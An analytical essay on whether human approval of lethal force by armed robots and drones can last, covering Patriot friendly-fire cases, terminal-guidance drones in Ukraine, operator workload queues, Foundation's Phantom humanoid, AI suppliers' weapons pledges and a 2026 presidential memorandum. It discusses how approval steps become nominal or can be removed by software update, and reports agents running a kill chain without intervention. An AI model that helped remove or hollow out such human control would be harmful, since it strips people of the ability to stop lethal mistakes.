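Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the inquiry's account in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the automatic signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched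 a missile that killed both men in the Tornado.

A person approved that shot, but the crew had little to check the symbol against. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the software would probably have stopped classifying it as a missile.

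After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries would then fire by themselves. The first available launcher fired at the false track, and its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

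The standby setting had become the approval step, but the officer who gave the approval thought it was something else. A company could create the same confusion by adding an approval step to a machine with an automatic mode, especially if the operator has to remember which mode it is in.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, its crews fired at nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test report, but those mistakes made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A robot patrolling a city would also meet far more harmless people than attackers, so even with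 a low error rate per person, many of its shots could hit harmless people.

The automation also worked as the Army intended. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of those missiles hurt anyone. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but recommended more oversight and control by operators.

The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the particular engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before such an approval can. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added false alarms to their training, but in 2017 Hawley thought their training was still too short.

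Bode and Watts note that since 1987 American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined that phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials consider the similar requirement of "positive human control" met even if it means little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

### From missiles to people

Some developers of armed robots use time pressure in the same way. The American company Foundation builds a humanoid robot, Phantom, that it wants armies to arm. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, envisions tapering human involvement where speed matters, for example when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review.

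Missile defence is a poor guide to most of the situations that robots able to use force would face. A missile can't surrender, and few harmless things fly towards a ship at 300 metres a second. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing someone else. A soldier at the checkpoint may also die if he hesitates, whereas the owner of a robot that waits may lose the robot, and can decide in advance to accept that loss.

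The argument from speed is stronger when the robot is protecting other people. If a gunman is about to shoot a hostage, an operator's three-second delay could get her killed. But Pathak's one-minute definition of an emergency would remove people from many decisions they have time to make. An operator with a live picture can often answer in a few seconds, and the Patriot crew, which had about a minute, would have done better to use more of it.

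Even in air defence, shooting only at munitions doesn't fully protect people. Bode and Watts quote a 2020 document in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accepted that guns like Phalanx seem to be under meaningful human control, partly because they target munitions and a person can override them. But both Patriot crews thought they were shooting at missiles. According to Iranian officials, the operator who shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020 thought so too. He had about ten seconds to decide and couldn't reach his superiors because of jamming or heavy network traffic. Bode and Watts think he was probably firing manually, in which case human approval didn't prevent the shooting either.

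A robot can act fast and still leave a person the decision to use force on somebody. It can move in front of a hostage, sound an alarm or shout a warning without waiting for approval. It can also aim while the operator is looking, so that her approval adds a second or two instead of ten. If an army needs a fully automatic mode, it can limit that mode to incoming munitions, to a small area and to the minutes when an attack is likely.

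### What a drone does when it loses its pilot

Jamming can cut off the person who is supposed to decide, even if that person has enough time to think. Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are small quadcopters known as FPVs, for "first-person view". The pilot wears goggles and steers using video that the drone sends by radio. A jammer near the target drowns out that signal with noise, often just before the drone arrives.

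A drone that loses contact with its pilot can abort its mission, continue towards a target the pilot has already chosen, or look for a target itself. Aborting is easy to build in. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance aircraft that lands itself at an emergency airfield when its link fails. But when a cheap attack drone aborts, it usually crashes and the attack fails.

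Terminal guidance lets the drone keep flying at its target after the signal is gone. The pilot marks the target while she still has a picture, and the software locks on to it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Russian intercept of a Ukrainian drone's video that shows this happening.

The pilot is still in the loop because she has decided to use force against a particular target. But she makes her last decision when the signal fails instead of just before impact, and how much earlier that is depends on the drone's distance from the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two kilometres in 72. The range of recognition software in Ukraine has increased from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two in good conditions, according to The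 Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. If pilots lock on as soon as the software can recognise the target, better software will end their control earlier in the flight.

Seventy-two seconds may not matter much when the target is a tank, but in that time a soldier can put up his hands or a civilian car can stop beside a truck.

### Drones in Ukraine, 2025 and 2026

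Armies adopt terminal guidance because it helps far more drones hit their targets. The Decoder's summary of a CSIS report puts the hit rate for FPVs at 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. The hit rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a reason to be optimistic, but pilots also describe needing the guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the callsign Mex says of a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

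The technology spread quickly. In 2024 Ukrainian forces bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about one in 200 of the drones the country made that year. Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, dates its large-scale use on FPVs to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. But a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with moving vehicles.

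People still choose most targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI helps with recognition, tracking and navigation, but these systems typically don't find, select and engage a target by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, agrees in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that such drones generally need an operator to identify the target. The Russian V2U may be an exception, if the Ukrainian intelligence about it is right.

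Kyiv has said repeatedly, at least in general terms, that any decision to strike must stay in human hands, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says in an interview quoted in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* that the aim is to automate "part of the chain of engagement", and that the goal is effectiveness, not 100 per cent autonomy. This goal is weaker than a promise of human control, because full autonomy might prove effective.

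Some makers are more eager to automate. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said a computer-guided system can notice a target sooner than a person and react better. He claimed there could be thousands of autonomous systems by the end of 2026. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, said Ukraine had partly built such autonomy into some devices. The discussion was about interceptors that would hunt Russia's long-range attack drones, and the case for automating attacks on drones is much stronger than for automating attacks on people.

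"Any decision to strike" is also open to interpretation. Mex told reporters that he can set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away, and that the software will refine the approach once the camera picks up the target. Its makers trained it to recognise types of vehicle such as cars, trucks and motorcycles. If Mex has already seen a particular truck there, he has selected it and the software only has to find it again. If he knows only that Russian trucks use the road, the drone will choose which one to hit. The Pentagon's definition would make the same drone, running the same software, autonomous only in the second case, since "trucks on this road" is a class and not a specific group.

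Some people would count decisions made before launch as human control in either case. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* argues that designers and campaign planners exercise control too. They do, but a planner who allows strikes on a road hasn't considered the driver of any particular truck on it.

Engineers can also protect the link from jamming. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's picture and commands and that radio noise can't jam. The pilot in the 110th Brigade expected such drones to become more common. A fibre limits how far the drone can fly and may snag on a tree, but the pilot can turn the drone away until the moment of impact. Where a fibre isn't practical, the software could drop its lock on a target after, say, 15 seconds without a signal, or refuse to lock on to people at all. With either rule, the army would miss some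 targets it could otherwise have hit.

### Ground robots with machine guns

Ukraine's armed ground robots are a useful comparison because they face jamming too, and people still mostly fire the robots' weapons by remote control. In late 2025 Ukraine's Third Army Corps said one robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days, needing only light maintenance and a new charge every two days. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about the war, describes the robots in that episode as controlled from safe positions. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports another case in which two Russian soldiers surrendered to land robots and drones, and the pilot could see their raised hands from miles away.

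Operators had also steered the ground robots by hand in an earlier assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, which involved dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) says that some of the vehicles carried machine guns. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes machine guns that track a target with AI but that a person controls remotely.

One likely reason for the difference is that a ground robot behind a wall can stop firing and wait for a lost signal to return, while an FPV drone in the air has only seconds before it hits something. The enemy may advance while the robot waits. If jamming lasts for hours, that could become a serious problem, and the army might then want the robot to defend its position by itself.

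So far, Ukraine has given ground robots more freedom to move than to shoot. Late in 2026 a National Guard unit reported that a robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand. According to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*, autonomous driving should keep robots moving when the satellite link fails, and would be most useful for evacuating the wounded. A robot that drives itself doesn't break a promise about force, but it lets an army send out more robots than it has drivers, and those robots still need somebody to approve their shots.

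### How many robots one person can answer

Ukraine was already using ground robots in large numbers in 2026, and UA.News reports that they carried out 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October. If armies arm a larger share of these robots, one operator may have to supervise many weapons.

The best-known trials of this kind were part of OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that ended in 2021. In field exercises at army training sites, one person directed a swarm of more than a hundred air and ground robots. Researchers estimated the person's workload from body sensors and found it manageable overall, with overloads lasting a few minutes. But the person gave orders to groups of robots, such as to surround a building, and software worked out what each robot should do. The robots carried no live weapons. The trials suggest that one person can direct a large swarm,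 but they don't show that the same person could judge a hundred requests to shoot.

A calculation shows why approval is harder. Suppose the depot's owner buys 20 patrol robots and hires one operator. Each robot requests approval three times an hour, at random moments. Her reviews take 45 seconds on average; many are quick and a few are long. The 60 requests take her 45 minutes of every hour, so she is busy 75 per cent of the time.

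Random requests often come close together, and three out of four will arrive while she is busy with another. For a queue with one server, random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average time from request to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of requests she can review in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. Here it is 1/(80 − 60) hours, or three minutes. About one request in five takes more than five minutes, and by then the man at the fence may have left.

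| Robots | Requests an hour | Average time to an answer, 45-second reviews | Average time to an answer, 10-second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 3 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 24 | 72 | 7.5 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 26 | 78 | 30 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 27 | 81 | grows without limit | 13 seconds |

Adding six robots makes the wait for approval ten times as long. With one more, requests arrive faster than the operator can answer them, so the queue keeps growing.

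Human approval would probably work less well than this in practice, because requests can arrive together and operators get tired. If a fox crosses the yard and all 20 robots ask about it at once, the last answer comes after about 15 minutes.

The owner can clear the backlog by telling her to spend ten seconds on each request. With 27 robots, she would then be busy less than a quarter of the time. Every robot would still wait for her approval, and the owner's figures would look good. But she couldn't call the gatehouse or study the video in ten seconds, and automation bias would make her likely to accept whatever label the robot had given the man. The Cipher Brief describes a similar danger in Ukraine, where armies may keep a human in the loop in name only while there are more targets than any operator can review.

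Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with command, partly in response to this. They expect the number of robots per person to rise, and think that approving every action would hold the robots back. They are right that more robots per person would mean longer waits for approval, but the owner has options besides replacing control with command.

He can hire a second operator. If the two share one queue and each review takes 45 seconds, 27 robots wait only about a minute on average. He can also reduce the number of requests, for example by having the robots combine all their requests about the same man. Or he can let each request lapse after two minutes and treat silence as a refusal. The queue then can't grow without limit, but the robots will sometimes hold fire when an operator would have approved. That is a small loss for a depot but could be a disaster for an army under attack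 by a hundred drones, which is another reason to keep the rules for shooting at drones separate from those for shooting at people.

A company that promises human approval could state how many robots one operator may supervise and the minimum time the operator must have for each review. Without those limits, a customer can buy so many more robots that human approval becomes almost worthless, even though operators still give it.

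### A mode that is only switched off

Under any of these pressures, an army or company may want to let its robots fire without approval. If the approval step is only a software check, the company can remove it from every robot it has sold through a routine remote update.

Suppose a company has 500 robots in service, and each would need a $2,000 part and a day's work before it could fire by itself. Breaking the promise of human control would cost $1 million and take 500 working days, and many people would see it happening. If only a software check prevented autonomous fire, two engineers might need a week to remove it. The company could make the change for one customer and not the others, and could tell itself the change was temporary. It could also do it in the middle of a battle, when the pressure is greatest and employees who object have the least time to argue. Bullfrog's software protections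 against autonomous fire may be well made, but Allen Control Systems has presumably kept the ability to change them.

The Army's experience with Patriot suggests how this can happen without any plan to deceive. Patriot had an automatic mode from the start because the mode was available from Safeguard. The instructions not to use it lasted until a threat appeared that it was useful against, and after that the Army had much less reason to switch it off.

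A cheap software update only helps a company if the autonomous mode works, and testing that properly may take much longer than writing the code. But robots that request approval produce test data every day. If operators accept 99 of every 100 requests, that rate alone wouldn't prove that the operators only add delay, though somebody will say it does. The company would also need to find out how many of the approved targets were wrong.

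Updates can also tighten human control. After an accident, a company could use one to change the whole fleet in a day, adding an approval step, lengthening the time for review or making locks expire sooner. Because software makes it easy to loosen or tighten control, much of that control depends on who can send an update and who has to agree to it.

Leaving out the autonomous mode is safer, but buyers of small drones can still add terminal guidance with a module that costs less than $100. The Decoder describes a Ukrainian recognition system the size of a bar of soap that fits several kinds of drone. The maker may have kept its promise and still have no control over what the drone does once someone adds such a module. For larger weapons, hardware interlocks that physically prevent a shot without the operator would make such changes slower and more expensive.

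## How buyers, rivals and governments press on the promise

A company that can remove its approval step with an update still needs a reason to do it, and the usual reason is competition. People who favour autonomous weapons often argue that no company can afford to keep a person in the loop for long. Their argument has four premises:

1. Waiting for a person's approval makes a robot perform worse.
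2. Buyers pay for performance.
3. Rivals will stop requiring approval.
4. A company that still requires it will then lose sales.

If all four premises are true, a promise of human control lasts only until a rival breaks its own promise. Each premise is true of some robots and some buyers, but there is less evidence for the third than its supporters suggest.

### What approval costs and what buyers pay for

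Requiring human approval reduces performance when a missile is seconds away or a jammer has cut the link, but it can improve performance if the buyer counts mistakes when measuring it. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interview from March 2025, describes how recognition software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they couldn't delegate such decisions to a machine. They kept human confirmation more for safety than for ethical reasons.

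An army will probably prefer a robot that waits for human approval before firing if one that doesn't wait sometimes shoots the army's own soldiers. This is only one incident, though, and better software could remove the reason for that preference. According to the same interview, Ukraine won't stop anyone in the country from developing autonomous weapons.

The second premise holds only if buyers can tell how well a robot performs. In a new market they often can't, and they pay for what the robot might do later. Foundation's Phantom humanoid has trouble staying upright, yet Foundation has received research contracts worth $24 million for it from the US Army, Navy and Air Force.

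Critics suspect that Foundation's connections helped it win contracts. Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in the company and its chief strategy adviser, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the contracts "corruption in plain sight", according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. Foundation acquired some of the contracts by buying another company, so its ties to him can't explain all of them.

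Buyers sometimes pay for human control as well. The Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog gun even though an operator has to approve its fire, and some buyers have asked for more human control. Whoever writes the buyer's requirements defines performance, and so decides whether needing approval counts against a robot.

### What rivals are doing

Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, defends armed robots by saying of the refusal to weaponise them, "China doesn't share that. Russia doesn't share it" (Washington Post, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review). He is probably right, but a country can arm its robots and still have a person approve every shot. The third premise therefore needs separate evidence that rivals are giving up human approval.

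Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese documents on humanoid robots, including procurement notices, patents and academic studies, and found serious military interest (Asharq Al-Awsat, *From Dance Floor to War*, September 2026). In May 2025 the People's Liberation Army invited bids to supply a humanoid robot, and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label the data that humanoids learn from. Researchers at a Chinese military university modelled an assault on a building by human troops and six robots, using equipment they thought might be available in five to ten years. They didn't specify the robots' weapons or rules of engagement, or how the robots would deal with civilians.

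Reuters found no evidence that China had put an armed humanoid into an operational unit. The few signs available suggest that China would keep human approval for the use of force. In July 2025 an article in the army's newspaper discussed how robots might get permission to fire on a living target that a human had verified. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, offers a remote-control system for its Fuxi humanoid, and in March 2026 China's defence ministry said that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control.

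These documents don't support the claim that China is already letting humanoids decide whom to shoot, although a ministry can easily make such statements and an army wouldn't publish everything it was doing.

China's four-legged robots are further along. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, which carries an earlier Reuters review, mentions state media images of armed Unitree robots in military drills. Unitree signed the 2022 open letter against arming such robots, and it didn't answer Reuters' questions about its work with the army. Someone else may have attached the weapons, in which case Unitree could have kept its word. The Polish site Spider's Web points out that the images also can't show who decides when the weapons fire.

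An army can see that its rival has armed robots but not whether they wait for human approval before using force. If it assumes they don't, it may drop approval for its own robots even if the rival never did. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, calls the situation a "slippery slope" in a TIME article that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026). She thinks that taking humans out of the loop has enormous appeal, and that the lack of transparency between the two sides makes matters worse. Fake videos add to the confusion. According to The Next Web, France 24 found that viral videos of a Chinese humanoid army were AI-generated.

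Even if China dropped human approval, its companies would have trouble winning sales in the United States, which banned most imports of new humanoid models in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. An American company loses Pentagon contracts mainly to other American companies, some of which advertise autonomy.

In a February 2026 test by the company Scout AI, somebody told a system of seven software agents where an enemy vehicle had last been. The agents planned the attack and sent out ground and air machines, which found and destroyed the vehicle without further human intervention. Colby Adcock, the chief executive, told TIME that agents could replace the whole kill chain and were "way better and faster and smarter". The company was then negotiating Pentagon contracts worth $225 million.

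A person had specified that vehicle, so the test may not have gone as far as Adcock described. But he presents the absence of people as a selling point, which is better evidence for the third premise than anything Reuters found in China.

It is harder to show that Foundation would lose sales by keeping human approval. Foundation claims to be the only American company that develops humanoids specifically for a broad range of defence work. If that's true, it has few direct rivals, and competition can't fully explain what Pathak has said about human control.

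### The Phantom and its contracts

Foundation's $24 million pays for research and trials, not a fleet of robots. Part of it comes under a federal scheme for small businesses, which in effect makes Foundation an approved military supplier. The company planned to train Phantoms with the Marine Corps to place explosives on doors, so troops could break in more safely. Pathak told the BBC that the robots in the American military pilot handle weapons but don't fire them (June 2026 report, reprinted by Hiru News).

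Foundation has sometimes made its government business sound larger than it is. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc told TIME that the company was in "very close contact" with the Department of Homeland Security about patrolling the southern border. In the summer, the department said it had no pilots or active prime contracts with Foundation, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border*.

Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026, initially to support reconnaissance at the front (Levytska, 2026, *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*). Accounts of the trials differ. In June Pathak told the BBC that weaponisation was part of the testing there. In July he said he expected to start testing weaponisation options "as early as next year" (Politis, *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*), and in September he described pilots in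 which the robots moved objects around. The June remark may have been about plans. The Next Web wrote in the spring that no humanoid had yet fired a weapon in a conflict.

The robot is far from ready to be a soldier. The MK-1 that the BBC saw had no battery, couldn't get up after a fall, and had weak hands without proper wrists. TIME's reporters watched Phantoms crash to the floor more than once. Foundation had planned to build 10,000 robots in 2026, but by September it had deployed about ten, and Pathak admitted to Hindustan Times that many of the earlier goals were "pretty ambitious".

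In November Foundation presented the MK2, which can carry 91 kilograms and is protected against rain and dust. Early production should start in 2027, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2*. The article also cites a report that the company had run short of cash in late October and was paying wages late.

Foundation's record proves little so far, because its robot can barely hold a rifle and the company has had no chance to break a promise about when it fires. Foundation's shortage of money may matter more, since a company that can't pay its staff on time is badly placed to refuse a large customer. Pathak doesn't sound inclined to refuse. In September Canal 26's *La startup respaldada por el hijo de Trump* (2026) quoted him as saying that Foundation would arm the robots if the Army asked. He was talking only about weapons, but the Army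 could also ask Foundation to drop human approval.

### What Pathak has said about who decides

By October 2025 Pathak had told NewsNation, an American news channel, that software would flag targets, chart paths and calculate trajectories, while people would make the final decisions about using weapons. *AI-powered soldiers*, the channel's report, mentions no exceptions.

He put it more neatly in Koetsier's *Terminator?*, an interview recorded at Thanksgiving that year, saying that military drones are "autonomous on how, but not on what". The machine works out how to move, and people decide where it goes and where it shoots. Phantom would work the same way, but he said it would still have to be "deadly", because enemies in a building wouldn't expose themselves to a harmless robot that came through the door first. In December, Alleyne (2025), in *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid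 Robots by 2027*, took this to mean that lethal decisions would stay under human control.

In March 2026 Pathak told the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT News that the person's command is "yes" or "no", and then the robot acts by itself. He said that such short communication gives outsiders less chance to hack the robot, and that the company foresaw no scenario in which it would bypass the human directive.

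A one-word command has advantages in a building where radio signals come and go. But suppose the robot finds a man with a rifle and receives a "yes", and then the man puts the rifle down. If the robot is no longer receiving messages, nobody can take the "yes" back, and only the software can detect that he is no longer a threat. One word also carries little information, so whether it covers only this man or also everybody in the next room depends on rules written beforehand.

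By June, Pathak had added exceptions. He told the BBC that people should approve any lethal force before the system acts, except where firing autonomously might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe. He also saw scenarios in which human authorisation was less critical. In July he made a similar point to the Washington Post, about tapering human involvement when a robot has less than a minute to act.

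If a robot has no time to ask a person whether to fire, it also has no time to ask whether the situation is a catastrophe, so the exception for catastrophes leaves both decisions to its software. Suppose a fleet of robots has 10,000 tense encounters, and waiting would be catastrophic in five of them. The software detects all five, but it also raises a false alarm in one of every 200 other encounters. The robots would fire without approval about 55 times, including about 50 times when there was no emergency.

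### A retreat, or an old view in full

The dated statements look like a retreat. Late in 2025 people were to make the final decision, but by the following summer there was an exception for when the robot had to act quickly. The comparison between March and June is the most damaging, because in March Pathak foresaw no scenario for bypassing a human and in June described some.

He may also have held one view all along and revealed more of it as interviewers asked for detail. The "yes" followed by independent action fits his Thanksgiving formula quite well, since the person decides what to attack and the robot decides how. His promise that nothing would bypass the "human directive" is ambiguous. The June exceptions contradict that promise if the directive is the order to shoot a particular man, but not if it's the order to clear a building, because a robot that shoots someone inside without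 asking is still carrying out that order.

The sources support only rough conclusions, because Koetsier's transcript is AI-generated, the March interview was published in Bulgarian, and the BBC and the Washington Post paraphrased the exceptions instead of quoting them. According to RBC-Ukraine, Foundation said again in November that it supports military use of its robots only if a human keeps the final decision on force, so it had not openly abandoned its promise.

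Each reading is probably right about a different statement. The "yes" or "no" command spells out an idea Pathak already had, but the exceptions narrow the promise he had made to the public. Even if he had the exceptions in mind in 2025, a buyer or soldier who relied on the promise then had no way to know about them.

The Next Web also finds a tension between the promise and Foundation's aim of reducing remote control over time. This is weaker evidence, because a robot can learn to climb stairs by itself without being allowed to shoot on its own. The aim and the promise conflict when a robot works so far ahead of its operator that nobody can follow what it sees.

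Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, although The Next Web writes that it does and the TIME article makes a similar claim. If it did, Foundation's exceptions would hardly matter, because its main customer would forbid them. Without that requirement, whether a human approves each engagement depends on what Foundation builds and what its customers ask for.

### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

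A robot maker may buy the AI model that makes some of its robot's decisions from another company. The suppliers of large AI models have made their own promises about weapons, and the Pentagon can put pressure on these suppliers by switching to a competitor's model.

Google made the broadest promise. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its work on Maven, a Pentagon project that then used AI to analyse drone video. That June Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, though it did not rule out other military work. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead.

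Google's 2018 pledge excluded weapons altogether, so it didn't need a rule about who decides to fire. When Google dropped the pledge, it made no narrower promise about weapons, only a general commitment to appropriate human oversight. A company that promises never to arm anything would do well to add what it will require if it changes its mind. Google's executives justified the removal with the competition argument, applied to countries instead of companies. The removal doesn't prove that Google went on to build autonomous weapons.

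Anthropic made a narrower promise. Its Pentagon contract barred using its model Claude to surveil Americans or to program autonomous weapons to kill without human involvement, according to The Independent (Uganda). Early in 2026, officials demanded the freedom to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused. Amodei's reasons concerned reliability, so his objection to autonomous weapons is conditional.

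At the end of February Trump ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation in a separate case.

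TIME's reporters noted that both of Anthropic's limits agreed with existing government practice. If so, the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may have a say in what the military does later, not about a use of Claude that the Pentagon needed that spring. But the limit on weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets the Pentagon approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so accepting it would have somewhat limited the government's freedom.

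The dispute bears on the fourth premise too. Anthropic lost a customer by keeping its restriction, as the competition argument predicts, but it lost that customer because the government objected to the restriction itself, not because a rival's model performed better. Several of Anthropic's competitors, including Elon Musk's xAI, then signed deals of their own, so the government gave up less by punishing Anthropic.

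OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately after the break with Anthropic, and said it had secured protections against the use of its system in autonomous weapons. The contract wording it published barred the system from directing such weapons by itself wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve each engagement, the restriction may exclude very little. The Pentagon could also weaken it by changing the policy, without asking OpenAI.

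In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal. She thought the company had not deliberated enough about lethal autonomy without human authorisation or surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight, though she did not object to national security work itself. The former members of Axon's ethics board made a similar complaint. Both companies agreed with their critics about the principle, at least in public, but moved too quickly for the discussion that might have tested it.

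OpenAI published new principles in July. According to The Spokesman-Review, the company ruled out backing weapons or other systems that use force built on its models "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters".

The promise covers force in general, so it would apply to a pepper-ball launcher as well as a missile. "Authorization" is also a little stronger than the "judgment" in the Pentagon's directive, because somebody has to give permission, not just think carefully. But "appropriate levels" comes almost word for word from the directive and leaves open what the person authorises, which could be a shot, an attack on a group or a whole night's patrol.

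The phrase about parameters makes the weaker meanings more likely. Limits on area, time and type of target are essential for a weapon that chooses its own targets, but would only be useful if a person approved every shot. The depot owner who sets his patrol robot to cover the yard from ten until six, then goes home, has authorised it and defined its parameters. Whether he has met OpenAI's standard depends entirely on what counts as "appropriate", and the quoted wording doesn't settle who decides that. If the customer decides, OpenAI has promised little more than to follow the customer's rules.

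### The government as a buyer

There is a serious argument for the demand for "any lawful purpose". Voters elect a government, not the directors of a software company, to decide how the country fights. A supplier with a veto could change its mind during a war, or use the veto to win a commercial dispute. Soldiers also can't plan to use a weapon if they don't know which orders its maker will allow it to follow.

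But a use can be lawful simply because no law forbids it. No American statute generally requires a person to approve each engagement, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and was already doing so in 2026. A company that accepts any lawful use has therefore agreed in advance to rules it hasn't seen. It can truthfully say that a human always decides only as long as the customer chooses to keep a human in that role.

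The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, which Trump signed in June 2026, puts similar pressure on all AI suppliers to the military and the intelligence agencies. The text published by the White House doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use". Instead it combines two clauses:

- Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
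- Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This extends to work they do as subcontractors.

An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year, but has to report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the second clause as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That reading makes sense after the dispute with Anthropic, and officials may well apply the clause that way, but the text is narrower. A single refusal during negotiations is hardly a repeated pattern, and the first clause is about a company's power to interfere with a system,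 which differs from selling a system that lacks some function.

The memorandum therefore weakens promises that depend on the maker's continued supervision more than it weakens promises built into the hardware. Suppose one company keeps the ability to switch off its robots remotely if an army disables the approval step. Agencies are supposed to eliminate that kind of power. Suppose another company builds a gun whose firing circuit needs an operator's button, and the company can't do anything to the gun after delivery. The army might refuse to buy it, but it couldn't fairly complain that the maker had kept a way to disable it.

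The first clause could also slow down improvements, because the company would need the government's approval for any material change. If a robot shot the wrong person, its maker might want to lengthen the review time for the whole fleet that same evening. The government may approve the change quickly, and an army has good reason not to want surprise updates during a battle. But the company could no longer promise the public that it would tighten control after an accident, because the government would have to agree.

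Subcontractors face a related problem. A robot maker that buys its targeting software from a company with strict limits might worry that the government will cut that company off. It might then choose a less strict supplier, even if no official asks it to.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, is harsher about the memorandum, saying it gives only "lip service" to consistency with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum does require military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and it keeps commanders accountable for the public's privacy and civil liberties. But it doesn't require a person to approve a shot. The policy is coherent, but by moving control from the manufacturer to the chain of command, it leaves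 manufacturers less able to keep their own promises.

### Paying for what works in combat

The Pentagon also plans to change how it chooses robots. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Agincourt. The project is to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts.

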